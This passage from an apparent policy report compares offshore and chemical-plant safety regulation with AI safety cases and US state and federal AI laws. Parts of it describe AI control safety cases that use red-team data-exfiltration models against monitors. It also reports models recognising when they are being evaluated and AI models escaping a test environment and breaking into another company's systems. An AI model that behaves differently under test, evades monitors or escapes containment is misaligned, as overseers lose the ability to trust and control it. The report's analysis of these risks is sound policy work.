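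The company then lists every hazard that could cause a major accident, such as a fire, a loss of control over a well, or structural damage that could kill someone. For each hazard, it estimates the likelihood and consequences of an accident and describes the measures that will control the risk. A gas leak might require detectors, automatic shut-off valves, a fire-resistant wall, and a route to the lifeboats that avoids the leak. The company must show that these measures meet the law, including the duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

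The company must also keep a list of the parts, including software, that could cause a major accident if they failed or that are meant to prevent one. An independent verifier examines these parts and the plans for maintaining them. The company appoints the verifier, who can't examine anything they have been responsible for. After Piper Alpha, the most important chapter is arguably the one on management, where the company has to show that it can control its contractors and audit itself.

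The operator sends the finished case to the regulator at least six months before the platform is due to start operating, whereas the AI Office may receive a developer's model report as late as the day of release.

HSE's staff then decide whether the argument is sound. During the first round of cases in the 1990s, they ranked their objections by severity. By March 1995 they had sent 13 notes on problems that an operator had to fix before HSE would accept its case and 575 on problems that might prevent acceptance, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). In a sample of the notes, almost 45 percent concerned engineering and 40 percent concerned the analysis of hazards and risks. As a result, operators installed new equipment and improved the fire protection on escape routes.

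*The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, HSE's guidance for its inspectors on an earlier version of the rules, stated that acceptance of a safety case "does not mean that the installation is safe". An operator had to "show" rather than "prove" its claims, and assessors were to use professional judgement "rather than extensive scrutiny". They relied on what the operator had written without verifying it. They could refuse a case if, for example, the hazard analysis was too weak to support decisions or further precautions were reasonably practicable.

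So the regulator needs to check the safety case against the platform later, and the regulations give it ways to do that. The operator must follow the procedures in its own safety case. Failing to do so is a crime unless, for instance, following them would have made people less safe and there was no time to revise the case. Braithwaite proposed a similar arrangement, in which the state would enforce rules written by the firm.

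The operator must review the case thoroughly at least every five years. To make a material change, it must submit a revision three months in advance, and the revision has no effect until the regulator accepts it. The bleach factory in Ohio could approve its own increase in chlorine flow, but a platform operator would need the regulator to accept an equally significant change.

The regulator can also demand revisions. If it doesn't accept what the operator sends back, it can suspend the whole safety case, and the platform must stop operating until the regulator lifts the suspension. It can also prohibit operation if it thinks the proposed measures against a major accident are insufficient. Neither step requires a court order, which federal OSHA would need to close a plant.

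### Seveso III

After the accidents of the 1970s, Europe adopted a law named after Seveso, an Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. The current version, the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), known as Seveso III, covers sites that hold more than a set quantity of dangerous substances. It divides these sites into two tiers by quantity. For chlorine, the lower tier begins at 10 tonnes and the upper tier at 25.

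These thresholds are much higher than the American ones. The Ohio factory's 20,000 pounds of chlorine is about nine tonnes, just under the threshold for Seveso's lower tier. But Seveso covers ammonium nitrate, which OSHA's list leaves out.

| | Lower tier (chlorine: 10 tonnes) | Upper tier (chlorine: 25 tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the authority before construction or operation | Yes | Yes |
| Written policy for preventing major accidents | Yes | Yes |
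| Safety report to the authority | No | Yes, with a review at least every five years |
| Emergency plans for the site and its surroundings | No | Yes, normally, with tests at least every three years |
| Longest normal gap between site visits | Three years | One year |

A safety report resembles a safety case. In it, the operator must demonstrate that it has identified its major hazards and taken the necessary measures against them. Before a new site starts up, the authority has to examine the report and tell the operator its conclusions. Unlike the British offshore rules, the Seveso directive doesn't require the authority to formally accept the report, though national law can. The authority must prohibit a site from operating if its measures are "seriously deficient", and may do so if the operator hasn't sent a required report on time. The duty to prohibit is unusual. OSHA and the AI Office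 may act against a dangerous plant or model, but they don't have to.

The operator must be able to prove at any time that it has taken all necessary measures. The authority must send its conclusions within four months of an inspection, and if it found an important breach, it must inspect the site again within six months. Anyone can ask to see an upper-tier site's safety report, although the operator can ask the authority to withhold confidential parts. People who live nearby must receive accident instructions without having to ask for them.

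The EU had 11,059 Seveso sites in 2022, according to the Council of the EU, and about 43 percent of sites were in the upper tier from 2019 to 2022. At the directive's normal intervals, inspectors would make nearly 7,000 visits a year. The actual number could be lower, because national authorities may set other intervals if they have systematically assessed each site's hazards. Even so, inspectors visit these sites far more often than OSHA visits most American workplaces.

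The EU already relies on direct state supervision for hazardous sites. It also adopted a directive on offshore oil and gas, which Britain implemented through its 2015 regulations while still a member. For most AI, the EU chose product-safety law, the approach it uses for household appliances such as kettles.

A reasonable explanation for the difference is that a chemical plant stays in one place, under one authority, while a product crosses borders. EU product law exists largely so that a company can sell the same thing in 27 countries after one assessment. This suits a CV-ranking tool fairly well, but it suits the largest models less well because they resemble chemical sites in some respects. There are few of these models, each is different, and a failure could hurt people who never bought the product. The EU also cannot easily argue that there are too many to inspect, since it expects its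 member states to visit thousands of chemical sites.

### Have accidents fallen?

HSE's interim evaluation contains the most direct evidence on offshore safety cases. It looked at 13 installations whose cases estimated risk before and after planned improvements. The operators' figures implied four deaths a year across all 13 before the work and 1.19 afterwards, a reduction of about 70 percent. Three old platforms, which had the most to fix, accounted for 82 percent of the improvement.

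These numbers are estimates rather than counts of actual deaths. They came from the operators' own safety cases, so they can't independently confirm that the safety cases worked, and they depended on the operators completing the improvements. HSE was also evaluating its own policy, and it acknowledged that the effect of the regulations was hard to isolate because companies had been spending heavily on safety since the disaster, some of it in anticipation of the new rules. Of 21 companies surveyed by researchers at Aberdeen University, nine acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management, and most of the others mainly credited Cullen's report.

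The same researchers collected more than 1,100 questionnaires from offshore workers. About 72 percent were more confident that their employers were managing the risks now that every installation needed an accepted safety case. But more than one in five thought that HSE wrote the safety cases. Managers complained about paperwork, and many had hired contractors to calculate the risks because they lacked the expertise.

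The regulations cost the industry an estimated £1.2 to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Before they took effect, HSE's economists had expected them to bring benefits of £2.6 to £4.6 billion over 15 years. Although the regulations were written in response to a catastrophe, most of the expected benefits came from fewer ordinary accidents, and only £1.1 billion came from a lower risk of catastrophe.

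The European figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. According to a European Commission statement published by EU Reporter, there were on average fewer than 22 major industrial accidents a year between 2019 and 2022, or roughly one for every 500 sites, and they did less damage than before. The Commission had already credited the directive with reducing accidents in an earlier report, according to Agence Europe's *Fewer major industrial accidents thanks to EU's 'Seveso III' directive*. But better equipment has also made factories safer, and there is no group of similar European sites outside the directive for comparison.

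Agence Europe's *European Commission records increase in incidents at offshore oil and gas installations* reported 37 offshore incidents in EU waters in 2022, up from 26 the year before. Inspections nearly doubled over the same period, from 248 to 485. One year's change is not enough to tell whether the platforms became more dangerous or inspectors found more of the incidents that were already happening.

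There is decent evidence that safety cases make companies find and fix hazards, but very little evidence of how many disasters they have prevented. The Californian and federal studies of OSHA's inspections were much better designed, but they measured ordinary injuries rather than disasters.

### The Nimrod

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 men on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence a couple of years earlier to find this sort of danger.

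Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated the loss, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented it. BAE had left about 40 percent of the hazards it identified "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified", and its customer accepted the work without realizing this. QinetiQ, which was supposed to give independent advice, approved it without a proper check. Haddon-Cave thought that nearly everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years, and that the safety case became a paper exercise to document that assumption.

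Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem is partly in the method itself. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't, a tendency called confirmation bias. She would rather have engineers try to show how the system could become dangerous. She also pointed out that there was little careful research on whether safety cases worked.

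Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who knew the aircraft write them. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to discourage the assumption of safety. He also recommended a more independent regulator for military aviation, which the government set up in 2010. An offshore operator at least has to satisfy an agency that doesn't own the platform. The Ministry of Defence, however, operated the Nimrod, was BAE's customer and judged whether the aircraft was fit to fly, so no outsider with the power to reject the safety case had read it.

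Other defenders have tried to change the method to address Leveson's objection. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, proposes that authors search for "defeaters", reasons why their own argument might be wrong, and record how they dealt with each one. This probably helps, but an author who wants a particular answer can choose weak objections. A hostile reader with enough time and the power to reject the argument seems a better remedy, though employing one is expensive.

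### Safety cases for AI

The idea reached AI in 2024. That March, in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four kinds: the model can't cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, or other trustworthy AI systems judge it safe. In October, in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Marie Buhl and colleagues described how companies could use safety cases in their own decisions and governments could use them in regulation. They thought safety cases needed much more work before they could be relied on heavily for either purpose.

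Britain's AI Security Institute has done much of that work, mostly by writing partial examples and finding out where they fail. Tomek Korbak and colleagues' *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025) concerns a model that a company uses internally and that might try to leak confidential data. A "red team" of testers builds a version of the model that tries to steal the data, and the company measures how often its monitoring catches the theft. The case depends on three assumptions, each of which a sceptical regulator can challenge: that the red team is at least as good at stealing data as the real model, that the monitoring works as well in real use as in the test, and that the company has allowed for error in applying the test results to real use.

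Another of the institute's examples, Buhl and colleagues' *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), tries to argue that a model is honest. The argument depends on training AI systems by having them debate each other, and on solutions to several research problems that were unsolved when the paper was published. It is therefore closer to a list of what one would need to know than to a case a company could submit.

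Some developers have adopted parts of the approach. Google DeepMind's safety framework, as revised in September 2025, calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached one of its danger thresholds. For some models that could speed up AI research, it also calls for a review before large-scale internal use. In October 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work or other people's. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and let METR review the argument. As part of the same practice, METR reviewed a later Anthropic risk report in October 2026, this time less favorably.

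Outsiders can find the weak steps in these documents, as they should be able to in a safety case. But METR could only publish its disagreement, whereas an offshore platform wouldn't start operating if the regulator reached a similar verdict on the operator's analysis.

### Chlorine and language models

An AI regulator with HSE's powers would still have a harder job than HSE, because the science behind an AI safety case is much weaker.

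At the bleach factory, as at any other, 71 kilograms of chlorine always react with 80 kilograms of caustic soda. An engineer can therefore work out how much caustic soda the plant needs to absorb a given flow of chlorine, and how much gas could escape if the supply failed. The quantity on site limits the worst case. The engineer also knows from records of many similar valves how often a safety valve sticks, for example once in every 100 attempts.

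Nobody has an equation of this kind to predict how a language model will respond to an unusual request, so developers mostly rely on tests. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, a standard statistical rule puts its failure rate below about 3 ÷ n, with 95 percent confidence. So 3,000 clean tests would support a claim of less than 1 failure in 1,000. A model that answers a million requests a day could still fail 1,000 times daily at that rate. Supporting a claim of less than 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean tests.

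Even that assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way in both. Unlike a valve, a model may be able to detect that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. If a model behaved better during tests, its safety case would look stronger than it should.

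If a valve and its backup each stick once in 100 attempts, both will stick once in 10,000 only if their failures are independent. Engineers can make independence more likely by buying the valves from different makers. A developer that uses one AI model to monitor another has less reason to expect independence, particularly if it trained both on similar data. It also has few accident records to help it estimate how often the two would fail together.

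The contrast with AI isn't complete. Piper Alpha exploded because one shift didn't tell the next about a missing valve, which chemistry could not have predicted. Every platform's safety case includes a judgement about people and management. Some parts of an AI safety case are fairly solid. A company can show who has access to a model's weights, or that the model fails at every step of a dangerous task even when experts help it. But the second argument holds only until someone trains a better model or finds a better way to use this one.

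For that reason, a regulator might do better to accept AI safety cases for narrow uses than to ask whether a model is safe in general. HSE accepts a case for a particular platform in a particular place, and the operator must revise the case if the platform moves. A regulator could likewise accept a case for running a model on the developer's own servers, with monitoring and an off switch, but reject a case for publishing the model's weights.

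## California and New York: from a proposed AI division to an oversight office

Between February and August 2024, successive versions of a California bill proposed three different state bodies to oversee the largest AI models. No version required a licence, so none of these bodies could have held back a model the way HSE can hold back a new oil platform. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that rely mostly on developers' own disclosures, and New York's law also creates an office to oversee the developers.

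### One bill, three regulators

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote California's SB 1047. The bill first assigned oversight to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most advanced models). Developers would certify their compliance each year. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047*, an analysis of this early version, the division would review the certifications, advise the Attorney General on possible violations, and issue guidance and standards. The California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024), the April text, would also have widened the crime of perjury, so an executive who knowingly signed a false certification could have been prosecuted.

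In June an Assembly committee proposed moving the division to the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. The division would also accredit auditors, charge fees and, from 2027, update the computation thresholds. From 2028 a developer would need a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection denied in its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), that the bill created "a state-sponsored licensing regime". That was correct, since a private auditor would have issued the required certificate and no public authority had to approve the model. But releasing a model without a certificate would have been unlawful, so an auditor could have held up a launch, much as a notified body can hold up a face-recognition system in the EU. Anyone who wanted a state safety regulator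 for AI should probably have preferred the June version of the bill to the one that passed.

After months of criticism from the industry, Wiener dropped the division in August.

| | Spring 2024 | June 2024 | August 2024, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State body | Frontier Model Division | The division, under a five-member board | A nine-member board alone |
| Who receives compliance papers and incident reports | The division | The division | The Attorney General |
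| The body's main work | Review certifications, issue guidance and standards | The same, plus accrediting auditors and updating thresholds | Approve another agency's regulations and guidance |

The final board would have included experts on weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, as well as someone from the AI industry. The industry seat might have been hard to fill, because no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The board would have approved the Government Operations Agency's rules on thresholds and audits, but it would have had no inspectors and no power to give companies orders.

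### From training run to release

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of more than $100 million. For example, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $200 million would have exceeded both thresholds.

Before training began, the company would have had to put in place protections against theft of the model, including by sophisticated attackers, and a way to shut the model down promptly. It would also have had to write a safety and security protocol describing its tests, its safeguards and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether staff had followed it. The company would have had to publish the protocol, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and send the same version to the Attorney General, who could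 have requested the redacted parts.

A "full shutdown" meant stopping the training, the model and every copy the company controlled. The company had to consider whether a sudden stop would disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a hospital network that depended on the model. Operators of large computing centres also had to be able to cut off a customer who was training or running a model there. They had to check the identity of any customer who bought enough capacity to train one.

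Before release, the company had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little supervision in ways that would be crimes if a person did them. Other harms of comparable severity counted too. The company had to record its tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

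The bill would also have barred the company from using the model internally, except to train or evaluate it. It would therefore have covered a powerful model that a Californian company kept for its own staff, which the EU Act may not cover.

The company would have had to send the Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days after the model's first use. A senior executive would have had to sign the statement and describe how they had checked that it was true. The company would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and hire an independent auditor every year.

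The state would have had little to examine before release apart from the redacted protocol. If the Attorney General learned of a dangerous launch in time, perhaps from a whistleblower, he or she would have had to ask a court to stop it, as federal OSHA must do to close a chemical plant.

The Attorney General could have sought these fines only if a violation had caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, so a company that skipped its tests without causing such harm or risk would not have owed them. For a first violation, the maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and for later violations it was 30 percent, so this company could have owed $20 million and then $60 million.

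### The dispute over the bill

Supporters of a regulator distrusted the companies' motives. In June 2024 a group of current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, wrote in an open letter that the companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis of the bill with the letter. The committee also argued that the bill would mostly require developers to do what they already claimed to do, since its risk assessments broadly matched the practices they described.

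A specialist body would have made it easier to decide whether a protocol is good enough. That decision requires knowing what a good test looks like, and the lawyers in a prosecutor's office usually don't. This argument fits the June version better than the final one, which sent the documents to the Attorney General and gave the experts a seat on a board that approves rules.

OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face all publicly criticised the bill, according to *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (Jackson, 2025). Critics called it a threat to innovation and objected to "technically infeasible requirements". Elon Musk supported the bill. Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening in a state bill, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

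The most serious objection concerned open models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and change. Suppose a criminal removes such a model's safeguards against use in hacking, then uses it to attack a power grid. The bill required the developer to take reasonable care that even modified copies didn't pose an unreasonable risk. Opponents thought this made developers responsible for strangers' crimes, and feared that companies would stop publishing weights.

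The bill limited this responsibility. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. The model had to have contributed materially to the harm, and information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count. Someone who spent more than $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 operations on adapting a covered model became a developer in their own right. The EU sets a similar threshold at a third of the original computation, or about 3.3 × 10^25 operations for a model of 10^26. The Californian wording was muddled. Read literally, the clause on smaller adaptations left out any copy that someone had fine-tuned for less than $10 million, so it would have missed most of the cheap modifications that people worried about.

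"Reasonable care" was also a fairly forgiving standard. The June version had required a protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk. The final version instead used the test from negligence law, and a court could compare the company's protocol with its competitors'. This comparison would have helped the defendant if the whole industry was careless.

Still, a developer can't take back published weights, so to take reasonable care it would have to test the model with the safeguards removed and ask what a criminal could do with it. For some future model, the right conclusion might be that nobody should publish it. Opponents thought this amounted to a ban on the best open models. According to supporters, a developer should be able to say what a criminal could do with a model before publishing it.

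### The veto, and whether size is a poor guide to risk

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He acknowledged the risks, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later noted, but objected to the bill's criteria for which models to regulate. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill covered large models even when they did something trivial, and ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

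The EU regulates AI by both use and size, so it offers a good test of this objection. Newsom was right that rules based on size miss a good deal. A CV-ranking tool may cost very little to train and still rank thousands of people unfairly, and only a law based on use will cover it.

But SB 1047 was about catastrophes, and the EU's list of high-risk uses doesn't help much with those. The drug-discovery program that generated 40,000 toxic molecules is a real example of the small, dangerous model Newsom warned about. It was far too small for SB 1047 to cover. Neither European track clearly covers it either, because designing molecules isn't on the list of high-risk uses and the program was too narrow to count as a general-purpose model.

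A law based on use is also hard to apply to a model that has no particular use yet. The same model can draft a wedding speech or look for holes in a bank's software, and its developer can't know in advance what customers will do with it. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, sorted AI by use alone. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models later, after ChatGPT's release made clear how badly such models fitted the scheme. The EU started with roughly the approach Newsom wanted for California, then found that it also needed a size threshold.

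His objection is strongest against the $100 million minimum, which only the legislature could lower. From 2027 the Government Operations Agency could have changed the number of operations, but as training became cheaper, developers could have built equally dangerous models for $90 million and escaped the law. The European Commission can designate a model below its threshold if the model is capable enough. California could have copied that power, which would have answered much of the objection without giving up the bill.

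A year later Newsom signed a law that also sorts models by size, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations, but reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small company with a dangerous model therefore has lighter duties than it would have had under SB 1047. The best defence of this is that the new law requires much less, so a badly placed threshold matters less.

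### What California enacted

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) in June 2025. The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, along these lines, and Newsom signed it that September. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that it intended "to create more transparency", and that safety would also depend on developers taking due care.

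SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments. The law forbids false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers.

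Developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, which otherwise deals mostly with earthquakes, floods and wildfires. They normally have 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

The new law has no Board of Frontier Models, required audit, shutdown duty or ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is about 13 minutes of turnover for a developer with $40 billion in annual turnover.

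The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for requiring disclosure and incident reports rather than approval before release. The free-market think tank argues that the field lacks agreed standards on dangerous behaviour, so the state should gather information before it writes stricter rules.

ARI, which campaigns for stronger AI rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law's weak point is enforcement. The law binds companies to their own commitments but has no systematic way to check that they keep them, so ARI says enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. ARI also quotes Newsom's own verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

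### SB 53's first year

SB 53's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to Pho, the state concluded that the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and a break-in at another company's computers normally causes neither. An incident in which a model deceives its developer can also count, but only if the deception occurs outside a test and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

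This is a bad threshold for reporting, because near misses are often the most useful reports a safety agency receives. American chemical plants must at least investigate theirs. Wiener said that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. It would have required a report within 72 hours if a model's unrequested behaviour, or a critical failure of the controls on it, demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. The escape would arguably have met that definition.

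By late August, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. A company may ask for regulation because it has learned something, or because new duties would also burden its competitors. Either way, the request made it harder to argue that the existing law was too strict.

In the next dispute, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in September of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including on the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the accusation is correct, SB 53 partly worked, because outsiders could compare what the company had promised with what it published. The accusation also fits ARI's prediction, since it came from a campaign group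 and no state inspector was responsible for checking.

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI that month and served a subpoena around 1 October (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued, saying that the company's lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). California can evidently act against a developer, but it sued about four months after the break-in.

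The fullest study of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and eleven others wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute. In their view, the law is meant to produce evidence for regulators, who may lock in bad rules if they act early but may be too late if they wait. They write that in the law's first year, risks that had been hypothetical became "serious, documented concerns". Models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

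The same authors think California still has to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework has to be, and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. They want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models, make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of building better AI.

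Overall, the writers call SB 53 a "critical first step". One of them now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and another, who had helped lead the 2025 report on which the law is based, has moved to Anthropic. Their closeness to the subject perhaps makes their criticisms more telling. They describe a law that trusts companies and lets the government verify what they say, but the year's events produced much less evidence that the government was checking companies' statements than that it was trusting them.

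It's too early to count incidents because the Office of Emergency Services won't publish its first anonymised summary of the reports until 2027. A low number won't be very reassuring if the reporting threshold excludes cases like the Hugging Face break-in.

### New York's office

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53, without the ban. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the remaining differences from SB 53 "minor but meaningful".

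The most meaningful difference between New York's law and California's is New York's oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which also licenses banks and cryptocurrency companies. From 1 January 2027, large developers must file disclosure statements with the office and pay fees that cover its costs. They must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

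The office can write rules, so if it finds that companies' frameworks are too vague, it can require more detail without waiting for the legislature. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable general power over frameworks. Fees should also help, because politicians who lose interest can cut the staff of an office that depends on the yearly state budget.

New York's oversight office is the closest thing an American state has enacted to the division dropped from California's SB 1047. It resembles the spring 2024 version of that division quite closely, since developers send documents to a specialist body that can set standards but can't stop a release. Developers file a disclosure statement but don't need the office's approval before launching a model. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is very little for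 the companies concerned.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the third law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers have until 1 January 2028 to comply with the duties on frameworks and audits (DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (Crowell's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*), ten times the EU's threshold for systemic-risk models. They define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue (KPMG, 2026).

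Illinois is the only state to require an annual independent audit. New York at first passed a similar requirement, but negotiators removed it after heavy industry lobbying, according to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026). The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer does what its own framework promises, so a developer that promises little can pass easily. Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation addressed this weakness by requiring an agency to approve the company's rules first, but none of the three states requires such approval.

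An audit still addresses part of ARI's criticism. If a developer promises to test every new model for dangerous hacking skills and skips a model, an auditor with access to the records should notice, while a journalist probably wouldn't. How well an audit works depends largely on who chooses the auditor and what the auditor is allowed to see, as it did in the breast-implant case.

John Bailey compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. He considers mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable place to start, but it is harder to decide what a state should do once the disclosures show a problem, and these laws mostly leave that decision to an Attorney General and a judge.

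### Back towards SB 1047

California began to reconsider in 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state recognise private auditors called independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which requires AI auditors to register. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains that neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. A developer that does can cite the audit in court if it is sued over harm, but the audit doesn't settle the case. The state has until May 2027 to set the criteria for recognising auditors, and the register opens in 2029.

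In September, after the Hugging Face hack, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up this work and recommend stronger measures, and they reported in November. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It also recommends that the state be able to order a model shut down immediately in an emergency and to limit recursive self-improvement.

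Much of this was in SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, but some of it goes further. SB 1047 would have required companies to be able to shut down their own models, but the state would have needed a court order to make them do it. The new proposal would give the state itself the authority to order a shutdown, and companies would no longer write the basic standards they had to meet. The published recommendations don't include a licence. Independent testers would check a model at each stage, but a company would not necessarily need the state's permission to go on to the next.

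The California Attorney General's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026) describes a proposed ballot measure that would create a seven-member AI Safety Commission. Companies would have to submit safety plans to the commission and notify it before expanding an AI system's capabilities. This advance notice would leave the commission better placed than the Attorney General under SB 1047, who might not learn about a more capable model until a month after its launch.

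Newsom leaves office in January 2027. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The federal government could still interfere. Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is targeting California's AI laws. A California law normally takes effect the January after it passes, so a bill signed in 2027 would not apply until 2028 unless two-thirds of the legislature voted to treat it as urgent.

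## The US government's pre-release review: approval without a statute

No federal law requires an American company to get permission before it releases an AI model. Yet in June 2026 the federal government took two of Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days. While they were unavailable, OpenAI withheld its new model from the public at officials' request. None of the state laws gives officials that much influence over a release.

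### From Mythos to an executive order

The change began with Mythos, the Anthropic model that the European Commission spent the spring trying to see. Mythos could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, so Anthropic shared it only with selected organisations through its Project Glasswing programme. On 30 April the Trump administration told Anthropic that it opposed giving access to about 70 more organisations, according to AI Law Wiki's *News-White-House-Opposes-Anthropic-Mythos-2026*, which cites Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal. By 5 May the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models, although some officials wanted only to see models early, without the power to block their release (Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026)).

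The government already had a body that tested AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. CAISI had evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic under public, voluntary agreements dating from 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May, and by then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments.

Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, recounts how the executive order nearly failed. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. They worried that the US would lose ground to China and that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement. Twelve days later, President Trump signed a version that cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30. Sacks called the cut "a game changer"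 because companies could now take part without delaying their releases (NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*).

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to produce a benchmark and a framework.

The benchmark is a classified set of tests that measure how good a model is at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects military networks, consults other officials and then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". This approach could cover a small model that is unusually good at hacking, which the computation thresholds in the EU and California would miss. But because the threshold is secret, a developer can't work out whether its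 model is covered until the government tells it, as it could with a computation threshold. The benchmark also doesn't measure other dangers, so a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

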